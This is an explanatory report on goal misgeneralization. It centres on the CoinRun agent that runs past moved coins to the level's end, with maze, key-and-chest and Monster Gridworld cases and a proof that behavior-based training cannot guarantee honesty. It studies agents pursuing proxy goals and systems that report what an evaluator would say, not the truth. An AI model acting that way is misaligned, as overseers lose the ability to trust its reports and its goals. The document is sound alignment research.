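# When an agent's concept matches a human one in training and differs elsewhere

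## What does it mean for two concepts to agree in training and differ elsewhere?

Many AI systems learn from feedback. Designers reward some outcomes, and the system adjusts until it reliably brings them about. People then describe the system by the goal it seems to pursue, such as winning a game or finding coins. This description can be wrong without anybody noticing, because the system may have learned to sort situations by a rule that gives the same answers as the human description in every training situation but different answers in later ones. The problem belongs both to the study of generalization, which asks how a learning system behaves on cases it did not learn from, and to AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

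A concept here is a subset of some larger set of cases, as in Mitchell (1997), *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning*. "Bird", for example, picks out some of the animals. Equivalently, a concept is a function that returns yes or no for each case. Mitchell's running example is the concept of days on which a friend enjoys a certain water sport. A concept in this sense doesn't need a name, and no one has to be able to state it. If a system treats two groups of situations differently, it is acting on a concept that separates them.

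### Training by reward, and the game CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns. At each step it receives some description of its situation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward, which is often zero. The designers write the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal settings, usually the weights of a neural network, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The network gets no other information about what the designers want. If they want an agent that collects coins, the network only receives a positive number at certain moments.

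The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them and kill the character on contact. The agent gets a fixed positive reward for taking the coin and no other reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps (an optimal player needs between 50 and 500, depending on the level).

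A program builds each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues wanted this variety to study overfitting, where an agent does well on levels it has practiced and badly on new ones. They trained some agents on as few as 100 levels and one on an unlimited supply, of which it encountered about two million. Each new attempt used a level chosen at random.

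An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in this way and how often each occurs. Situations that are absent from the distribution or very rare in it are off-distribution. The agent's behavior helps shape the distribution, since a better player sees many more right-hand ends than a beginner that keeps dying near the start.

Cobbe and colleagues tested their agents for overfitting on new levels, but the same program built those levels and again put the coin at the far right. An agent that heads for coins and an agent that heads for the right-hand end would therefore do about equally well, however many new levels the test included. The coincidence comes from the level design, which could easily have been different. The same researchers also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over the platforms, and there the two agents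 would behave differently almost at once.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose goal matches the intended one in training and differs elsewhere. It uses the version of CoinRun from the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games for research on generalization that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

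### The disagreement set

Take two concepts, *c* and *c′*, each of which returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) for every situation *x*. Their disagreement set contains the situations that they sort differently:

D(*c*, *c′*) = { *x* : *c*(*x*) ≠ *c′*(*x*) }

Let *c* be "the character has reached the coin" and *c′* be "the character has reached the right-hand end". The disagreement set then contains situations where the character reaches a coin halfway along the level, and situations where it reaches the right-hand end and there is no coin there. Ordinary CoinRun levels produce almost none of either.

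Two concepts agree in training when their disagreement set has a probability of zero, or close to zero, under the training distribution:

P_train( D(*c*, *c′*) ) ≈ 0

Learning theory has used the same quantity for some time. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) study systems that learn in one setting and work in another, such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. They define the probability, under a given distribution, that two hypotheses disagree, and compute it separately for the old and new settings. For yes-or-no concepts, this is exactly the probability of the disagreement set.

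The set of cases where two concepts differ stays the same when an agent moves from one setting to another, but the probability of meeting those cases changes. "Coin" and "right-hand end" differed throughout training on coins halfway along a level, but no such coins appeared. One edit to the program that builds the levels can raise the probability of such cases from zero to nearly one.

The definition requires a probability near zero, rather than exactly zero, because real training data is rarely perfectly clean. If one level in 100,000 had a misplaced coin, an agent that played two million levels would encounter about twenty such levels. The two concepts would still count as agreeing in training. Whether the agent could learn anything from twenty exceptions depends on how it learns.

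Disagreement sets can also gain cases that no designer put there. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. For most of history a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together, so "the heart has stopped" served well enough as a definition. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, or to replace it. Franklin and colleagues remark that a police robot with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

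People had to revise their own concept of death when the new cases arose, and it is not obvious that the old concept already determined how to classify them. We can say that an agent's concept differs from a human one in some situation only if we know what the human concept implies there. This is easy for a coin on a ledge, but the boundaries of harder concepts may be unsettled in exactly the cases that matter.

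### Counting the rules that fit

A small example lets us count exactly how many concepts can agree with a given one in training. We can describe each situation in CoinRun by three yes-or-no features: whether there is a coin, whether there is an end wall, and whether this is the right edge of the level. These allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but in training the three features always occur together or not at all, so only two of the eight come up.

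| Coin here | End wall here | Right edge here | Occurs in training | Answer of the rule "coin here" | Answer of the rule "right edge here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
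| no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

A rule over these features gives a yes or a no for each of the eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Training fixes the answer as yes when all three features are present and no when none is. The other six answers are free, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything the agent has seen. These include "coin here", "end wall here", "right edge here", "any of the three" and "at least two of the three", along with many that people would have little reason to name.

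Exactly 32 of the 64 rules answer yes on each combination that never came up in training, and the other 32 answer no. Mitchell explains why this holds in general. If a rule fits the data, flipping its answer on one unseen case gives another rule that also fits, because the answers on the seen cases don't change. So the rules form pairs, with one rule in each pair answering yes on that case and the other answering no. Even though it fits the training data, one of the 64 rules gives the opposite answer to "coin here" on all six unseen combinations. It returns yes when all three features are present, and otherwise only where there is a wall or an edge and no coin.

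More practice of the same kind doesn't reduce the 64 possible rules, because every situation in it falls on the first two rows of the table, whether the agent plays two million levels or two billion. A single level with a coin in an open spot, away from any wall or edge, would fix a third answer and cut the number of rules to 32. Narrowing them to one requires examples of all six missing combinations.

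Excluding implausible rules from the 64 can still leave several that fit the training data. If the learner may use only rules that list required values for some of the features, such as "coin here and end wall here", seven still fit, including "coin here" and "right edge here". Such a restriction can nevertheless exclude most possible concepts. In Mitchell's example, there are 96 kinds of day and therefore 2⁹⁶ possible concepts, of which the restricted form allows 973. Mitchell argues that a learner without any prior assumption about the answer has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of the fitting rules over others, and every system that generalizes has one.

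The training data does not determine which of the 64 concepts a trained agent ends up with, so something else must. That does not make all 64 equally likely. The small example also understates the problem, since an agent that learns from images can draw on far more than three features.

### Grue, and creatures with kidneys

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this logical point long before reinforcement learning, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the word "grue". For some future time *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations therefore support both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue, but the two claims conflict about the emeralds that no one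 examines before *t*.

Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is a trick word with a date hidden in it, arguing that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse case, blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen. Which rule looks simple therefore depends on the vocabulary. This matters for artificial agents because the features a network picks out of an image are not guaranteed to match the words its observers would use.

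Quine (1951) gives a plainer example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning, but they perhaps have the same extension, which is the class of things a term is true of. In this report's vocabulary, the disagreement set of the two concepts may contain no actual creatures, only imaginable ones. CoinRun is less extreme, because moving the coin is enough to make its two concepts disagree. Quine also notes that two definitions that sharpen an everyday word may "serve interchangeably within the favored contexts but diverge elsewhere", which is close to a description of the CoinRun agent.

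### Inferring a goal from behavior

People often infer each other's goals from behavior. Someone who sees a neighbor running toward a bus stop concludes that the neighbor wants to catch the bus, and predicts that the neighbor will stop running if the bus pulls away. In goal inference, an observer watches an agent, names a goal in the observer's own words, and uses that name to predict what the agent will do next.

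Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a formal version of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the reverse problem of starting from optimal behavior and recovering the reward function it optimizes. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes their method as looking for a reward function under which the observed behavior is optimal, then applying further criteria to choose among the candidates. The further criteria are needed because more than one reward function usually qualifies, much as 64 rules did above.

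Langosco and colleagues argue that knowing which reward the designers used does not settle what a trained agent is after. An agent trained on one objective may come to pursue a proxy that goes along with that objective in training but can diverge from it later. They therefore distinguish the intended objective, which the designers rewarded, from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to pursue when circumstances change. A neural network's weights do not come with a readable list of goals, so behavior is the most accessible evidence of what the agent is pursuing. The distinction also matters for safety. An agent that breaks down in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong objective can use all its skill in ways that do harm.

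*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behavior consistent with a goal when one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The same behavior may be consistent with several goals, and the one an observer infers depends on the hypothesis space, the set of goals the observer considers. Inferring a goal this way involves no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

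An observer trying to infer an agent's goal might consider "collect the coin" and "avoid the obstacles" but not "get to the right-hand end". After thousands of training levels, the observer settles on the coin, and every further training level fits that guess. Then someone builds a level with the coin on a ledge near the start. The observer predicts that the agent will climb to the ledge, but the agent has been heading for the right-hand end all along and runs straight underneath.

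## What did the CoinRun agent learn to pursue?

Langosco and colleagues gave trained agents levels much like the one with the coin on the ledge, and then also changed other parts of the level. Everything the agent did in training fit three descriptions of it, that it seeks the coin, that it goes to the end wall, and that it moves right. The altered levels were the first in which these descriptions led to different predictions.

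Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained small agents for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Its network had no memory and chose each action from the current picture alone. The experiments show that failures of this kind exist, but Koch and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the failures will occur in the problems people care about.

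### Moving the coin

The test used generated levels that the agent had never seen, with the coin at a random spot it could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the far right, still avoiding enemies and obstacles competently. Sometimes it ran or jumped into the coin by accident, which ended the level.

Koch and colleagues sorted the levels in which the agent missed the coin into two groups. In a capability failure, the character dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In an objective failure, it misses the coin but reaches the end. Only objective failures count against the description "seeks the coin". A coin-seeking agent that jumped badly would also miss many coins, but it would die on the way to them and have no reason to finish at the right-hand end.

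Other teams have since seen the same behavior in their own agents. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a network that did have a memory, and averaged their results over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, followed the original training procedure and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained another agent, which jumped over a coin in the middle of the level and kept going right.

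The behavior also appears in an agent published before the first paper about it. The agent comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues of how a CoinRun agent's network processes what is on the screen. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared) and Langosco (2021) moved the coin for that agent, and it ran to the end of the level as their own had.

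Small agents in mazes have produced similar results. Koch and colleagues' maze agent kept going to the corner where the cheese had always been in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 maze agents and found that visible features such as shape drove which objects they pursued in unfamiliar mazes.

### A wall that does not stop the agent

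Since the agent was not pursuing the coin, the natural next description is "it goes to the end of the level", and nearly everyone who watched the videos adopted it. Hilton commented under the post that there was "no doubt" that this described the agent best.

Koch and colleagues describe what the agent learned in two ways without separating them. They write that it learned to "reach the far right end of the level", but they also classify the same result as an action space proxy, a rule about which way to move that doesn't refer to anything in the picture, and state it as "move right". These are different concepts in the sense of the previous section, because the first sorts situations by whether the character has arrived somewhere, while the second applies equally well at every point along the way.

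Ordinary levels can't distinguish an agent that heads for the wall from one that only pushes right, because both end up against the wall and stay there until time runs out. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent in this position, jumping up and down at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues therefore changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. If the wall were the agent's destination, the character would probably stop there, or at least hesitate. It passed through in all 114 trials. If the trials were independent, the agent is unlikely to stop at the wall more than about 3% of the time.

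"Moves right" is the simplest description that fits the results of both tests. Perhaps the agent was heading for the wall and drifted on after reaching it, since training levels always ended there and it never learned what to do next. But that description makes the same predictions as "moves right", so mentioning the wall adds nothing. The conclusion rests on a single set of agents, because the teams that repeated the moved-coin result did not repeat the test with the wall.

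The layout of CoinRun suggests why moving right would be enough in training. The game is a side-scroller in which the view travels with the character, so for much of a long level neither the coin nor the end wall is on the screen. During that time, an agent without memory can respond only to the ground and obstacles in front of it, and even a perfect coin-seeker would move right and try not to die. Moving right is still correct when the coin comes into view and remains so until the end of the level.

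### The critic's different proxy

Koch and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method, in which one network has two outputs. The actor assigns a probability to each possible action, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. During play, only the actor's probabilities determine what the character does, so the critic can rate a situation highly while the actor moves the character out of it.

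jbkjr and Langosco first plotted the critic's estimate over one episode with a moved coin. The estimate may have reacted a little when the coin appeared; they considered this plausible but not certain. It rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall. One episode is thin evidence, and the 2022 paper followed it up with 950 images. The critic valued the end wall most, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates.

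The agent's critic and actor learned different proxies from the same levels. The critic's estimates tracked the end wall, while the actor's choices tracked the direction of travel. This is probably because they have different jobs. The critic has to predict reward, and in training a wall on the screen meant that reward was seconds away. The actor only has to pick actions, and seeing the wall never changed which action was best.

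This makes it harder to tell what the agent values. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was pursuing the wall, and would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at a wall it could pass through.

It is less clear whether the network registers the coin at all. *Understanding RL Vision* uses attribution, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to one of the network's outputs. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer did so. They also looked at the network's features, the patterns that its units respond to. One feature had clearly picked out coins on ordinary levels, but on the altered levels coins appeared in several features, mixed with surroundings such as buzzsaws or colored ground.

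jbkjr and Langosco judged the results for the features somewhat inconclusive, and Hilton pointed out a complication. The published agent had learned on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more had changed for the network than the position of the coin. Attribution maps in the 2022 paper point the same way as the critic's numbers without settling the matter. The end wall looks more important than the coin, which may still count for something.

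Trinh and colleagues go further and suggest that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They were studying whether an agent could avoid the failure by asking a supervisor for help when uncertain. Their agent hardly ever asked when it encountered the misplaced coin. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. They interpret this as the agent realizing there that no coin is to be found. A simpler explanation is that the network had never encountered a character standing at the wall with the game still running, because in training the level ended there.

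Their evidence about the coin comes from two helper programs, which they trained directly on the altered levels to decide when the supervisor should take over. The one that received the raw picture called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the picture, and it called for help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). This second program had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often happened to lie.

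That fits a network that discards the coin but doesn't prove the network does so, because a helper that does well using ledges would gain little from using a faint trace of the coin, even if there is one. Together with the attribution results, it supports the weaker conclusion that whatever the network registers about the coin had little influence on where the character went.

### Why counting coins does not reveal the goal

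A simpler way to assess the agent would be to count how often it gets the moved coin. Armstrong and colleagues did this for a standard agent, as a baseline for their own corrected agent. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the 50,000 levels, which on its own makes it look like an agent that seeks the coin but is mediocre at getting it.

They then wrote a policy that involves no learning and ignores the screen. It switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. This policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels. A character that travels from one end of a level to the other will run into a randomly placed coin more often than not, so most of the standard agent's score reflects how the levels are built.

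The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the agent's score over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points, but its cause is unclear. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent survives longer because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. A slight attraction to coins would also raise the score. Both explanations fit the two percentages, so Armstrong and colleagues watched what the agent did, and saw it continue past coins it could have collected.

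Two imaginary agents make the problem plain. Suppose that each plays 1,000 levels with moved coins. The numbers are invented.

| Imaginary agent | Gets the coin | Dies or gets stuck | Misses the coin and reaches the end | Gets the coin when the coin is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin, plays badly | 590 | 410 | 0 | far fewer |
| Heads right, plays well | 590 | 50 | 360 | 590 |

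Both agents score 59%, but they differ in the two middle columns, which show the capability failures and objective failures that Koch and colleagues counted. The last column reports a different kind of check, which changes only what the agent can see, not its skill.

Shah and colleagues ran this check by letting the original agent play levels in which the coin was present but invisible. It earned nearly the same average reward as when the coin was visible, so it must have been collecting coins by chance. This is stronger evidence than any success rate, although the average could hide a few situations in which seeing the coin helped and others in which it hurt.

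Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used the policy that only moves right, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the corresponding result in the earlier paper, and that one of its authors confirmed the difference in baselines. The disagreement between the 59.13% and the failure rates in the 2022 paper is mostly due to the teams measuring different things.

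A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), studies a mouse agent that looks for cheese in a maze. It scores each agent on the suspected proxy goal as well as the intended one, because a low reward on the intended goal could come equally from pursuing the proxy or from incompetence.

### Small changes to training

Koch and colleagues also tested how easily the failure could be prevented. They trained agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time, then tested them all on levels where its position was always random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent missed it and ran on to the end. adamShimi, a reader of the forum post, noted from the graph that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third.

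At the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent that only runs to the end misses about 41% of moved coins and hits the rest by accident. If 2% of training levels have a moved coin, such an agent misses the coin in about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of all its levels. This estimate is rough because the figures come from two different set-ups. It suggests that losing less than 1% of the available reward, repeated over 200 million steps, was enough to change most of the behavior.

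adamShimi also pointed out that, in the same graph, agents trained with more moved coins had fewer objective failures but died or got stuck more often in the test. adamShimi guessed that a few moved coins may be enough to push an agent away from simply going right, but not enough to make it good at the more complicated task that replaces it. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin regularly within a limited stretch of the level, instead of occasionally to anywhere in it. In one version, they placed the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level, at 80%, 90% or 100% of its length. The agent trained this way then collected coins throughout the level, including in the left-hand part, where it had never encountered one. In the videos on Shah and colleagues' page, the original agent runs to the end and waits there until the episode times out with no reward, while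 the agent with the varied training goes for the coin wherever it is. Both dodge monsters and obstacles.

The training data for this second agent still left most of the level untested. The agent did not learn "collect coins, but only in the last fifth of the level", though that would also have fitted the data. So data that rules out one unwanted concept can lead an agent to the intended one even though many others remain possible. But in both experiments, the researchers knew in advance that they had to separate the coin from the end of the level.

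### One agent, several descriptions

Writing about AI safety often uses the CoinRun agent as an example, but descriptions of its goal vary. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent "learns 'go to the end of the level'". In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), it "keeps running to the end", which the paper compares to language models learning to choose an answer by its position. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the agent as learning "directional preferences" and, in the next sentence, as heading for the endpoints of levels.

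According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the coin was always in the same location during training, and after researchers moved it the agent ignored it and "navigated to its original location instead". This works as a one-line summary for policymakers, but it isn't literally accurate. The test levels were new, so the coin had no original location in them, and the training levels shared only the rule that the coin was at the far right of the generated layout. The phrase also suggests that the agent was looking for the coin where it used to be, which would lead readers to expect the character to stop where the coin would normally have been, but it didn't stop there at the permeable wall.

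Of these phrases, "directional preferences" fits the wall experiment best. "End of the level" also fits if it means only "as far right as possible". The difference between the end of the level and the farthest point right never matters in levels with a solid wall, which is presumably why people have seldom distinguished them.

Koch and colleagues didn't claim that "end of the level" was more than an observer's label. Their idea of a behavioral objective follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. By this standard, "end of the level" was a better description than "seeks the coin", because it correctly predicted the agent's behavior when the coin was moved. It failed only when the wall became permeable. The critic's estimates did depend on the wall, but the actor's choices,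 which the label was supposed to explain, show no sign of depending on it.

"Moves right" is also an observer's label, and it is incomplete. The trained agent jumps gaps and avoids monsters, and in one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, it stays on the left, short of a group of monsters, and makes no progress. "Moves right where it is safe to" might be a better description, and it begins to sound more like a habit than a goal.

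Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction precise using a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues devised in 2018. The method compares two explanations of an observed path. In the first, an agent with a destination produced the path. To calculate the path's probability, the method treats every accessible place as an equally likely destination and allows for some random steps. In the second, a device with no destination produced the path by following a fixed rule that sets each move according to whatever is directly in front of it. The explanation that makes the path more probable is the better one. Langosco and colleagues applied the method to simulated paths on a 20 by 20 grid, where both probabilities are easy to compute.

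For the CoinRun agent, the two accounts would often predict the same behavior. In a level that runs from left to right, an agent trying to reach the far right and a device that outputs "right" for nearly every picture will take much the same path. But if the only route forward first leads back to the left, the device would keep pushing against the obstacle, while the agent would turn around.

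## Why does training not decide which concept an agent learns?

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent earns the same reward whether it seeks the coin or moves right, so the reward does not favor either behavior. A more accurate reward would not help, because an agent that ignores coins could still earn every point.

Shah and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the agent exploits their mistake. In goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct, but it covers few or none of the situations where the agent's concept differs from the human one.

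### What perfect feedback leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) based a proof on this observation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an agent's environment with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which. Some variables are facts about the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the utility, the score that the agent trains on. A change of circumstances gives some variables new probability distributions. For instance, if a weather-reporting system starts to receive reports from a hotter country, the distribution of its temperature variable changes. An agent is a rule that gives a policy (a way of choosing actions) for each possible distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it gives the best possible policy for each of them.

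Let *U* be the utility that the designers reward, *Ũ* some other utility, and *S* the set of training distributions. Friedl and colleagues then define three terms:

- Training is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* if, on every distribution in *S*, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- *Ũ* diverges substantially from *U* if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* scores very badly on *U*.
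- An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable at *U* on the training distributions but, on new ones, is robustly capable at some *Ũ* and scores very badly on *U*.

Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable on *S*. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* on every distribution. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for *U* throughout training, so the method may produce it. But since the two objectives diverge, it scores very badly on *U* on some other distribution. CoinRun is roughly this case, where *U* is reaching the coin and *Ũ* is reaching the right-hand end.

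The proof requires every policy that is optimal for the proxy to be optimal for the intended goal, but it doesn't require the reverse, which is the other half of the ambiguity condition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses this weaker condition to define the levels that give no training signal against the proxy.

Friedl and colleagues wanted the lemma for a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". Developers want an AI system to report what it believes, including about things they cannot check. In the proof, an honest answer is the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. Developers cannot reward honesty directly, because they don't have direct access to the system's beliefs, so they can only reward answers that they judge to be true.

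Suppose a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from the labels of a human engineer, who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say about it. The disagreement set of these two concepts contains the code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and none of that code appears in training. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that gives the evaluator's answer.

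Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator always judges by its own best guess, never errs on the training distributions, and errs on at least one distribution outside them. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. So no such method that depends only on behavior can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback. The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

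Formally, a training method is "indifferent" between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem covers only which agents developers can rule out and gives no probabilities, so it would hold even if 99 of 100 training runs produced an honest agent. Developers could avoid its conclusion by learning enough about their algorithm's tendencies to rule out the simulator, or by selecting agents based on their internal workings as well as their answers.

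Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that a question always refers unambiguously to one of them, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. The agent therefore has the concept "the code is correct" available, but training can still leave it acting on "the engineer would call the code correct". A system that divides up the world differently from its developers may have no variable that matches the question. Friedl and colleagues leave this case, which they call ontology mismatch, to later work.

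### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Real learning algorithms favor some concepts over others that fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues write that when several settings of a network fit the training data, the one that training reaches depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values of the network's weights. They add that their account of goal misgeneralization shows that an agent could learn either the intended goal or another one, but cannot predict which.

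Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to misgeneralize in this way. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail in any new setting. Second, there must be a proxy for the intended objective. Most practical problems meet both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

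Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the true objective when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it uses features that are simpler or that the network favors, or because it brings more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people care more about food and love than about maximizing that number. A meal provides feedback several times a day, while the number of someone's descendants takes generations to become clear. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 result by Satinder Singh and colleagues that a learner with limited experience or computing power often scores higher on the true objective if it trains on a proxy. So a proxy isn't necessarily worse to learn in the training environment.

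Langosco and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes, starting from the agent, drawn as a mouse, that kept going to the corner where the cheese had always been. They trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

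A mixed strategy may explain this. A mouse that heads for the corner and looks for the cheese only once it gets close loses little time if the cheese is always near the corner. The enlarged region rules out always going to the exact corner but still rewards heading that way.

A game with keys and chests illustrates the effect of frequent feedback. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys, and uses one key to open each chest. It receives a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which were displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

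Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent needed keys to get the reward, and when it was short of keys in training, getting them was almost its only difficulty. The concepts "worth collecting" and "a key" applied to the same objects until keys became plentiful.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, proposes a geometric reason why training might favor simple goals. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A goal that takes few weights to specify leaves the others free, so the points that produce it fill a region of high dimension. In three dimensions, fixing one coordinate leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search from a random starting point is more likely to reach the surface. The post conjectures that "go to the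 end of the level" takes fewer weights to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", but it includes no experiments. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much space each solution occupies.

### When the training data contains the answer

Shah and colleagues also built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which agents still pursued the wrong goal even though the training levels, unlike CoinRun's, contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't outrun them. The best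 strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Each agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. For each training length, they trained ten agents that differed only in their random starting point, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight.

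Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had little practice without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random.

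The agents with short episodes had received points for eating apples and had never received a point for picking up a shield. A person could have worked out from this experience that shields have no value of their own. But the algorithm makes actions more likely when better results follow them, and better results followed picking up a shield as long as a monster was likely to attack. It doesn't first infer what earns points and then plan for a world without monsters, which is probably why the evidence about apples and shields had so little effect.

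Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would do well in training, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them. The agents with short episodes ended up between the two. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than the agents with 200-step episodes, but they didn't ignore apples.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a theorem that helps explain such cases. It covers training that stops when an agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than an amount *C*. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that training would accept is ideal for the proxy in later use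 but falls short on the intended goal there by more than β × *C*.

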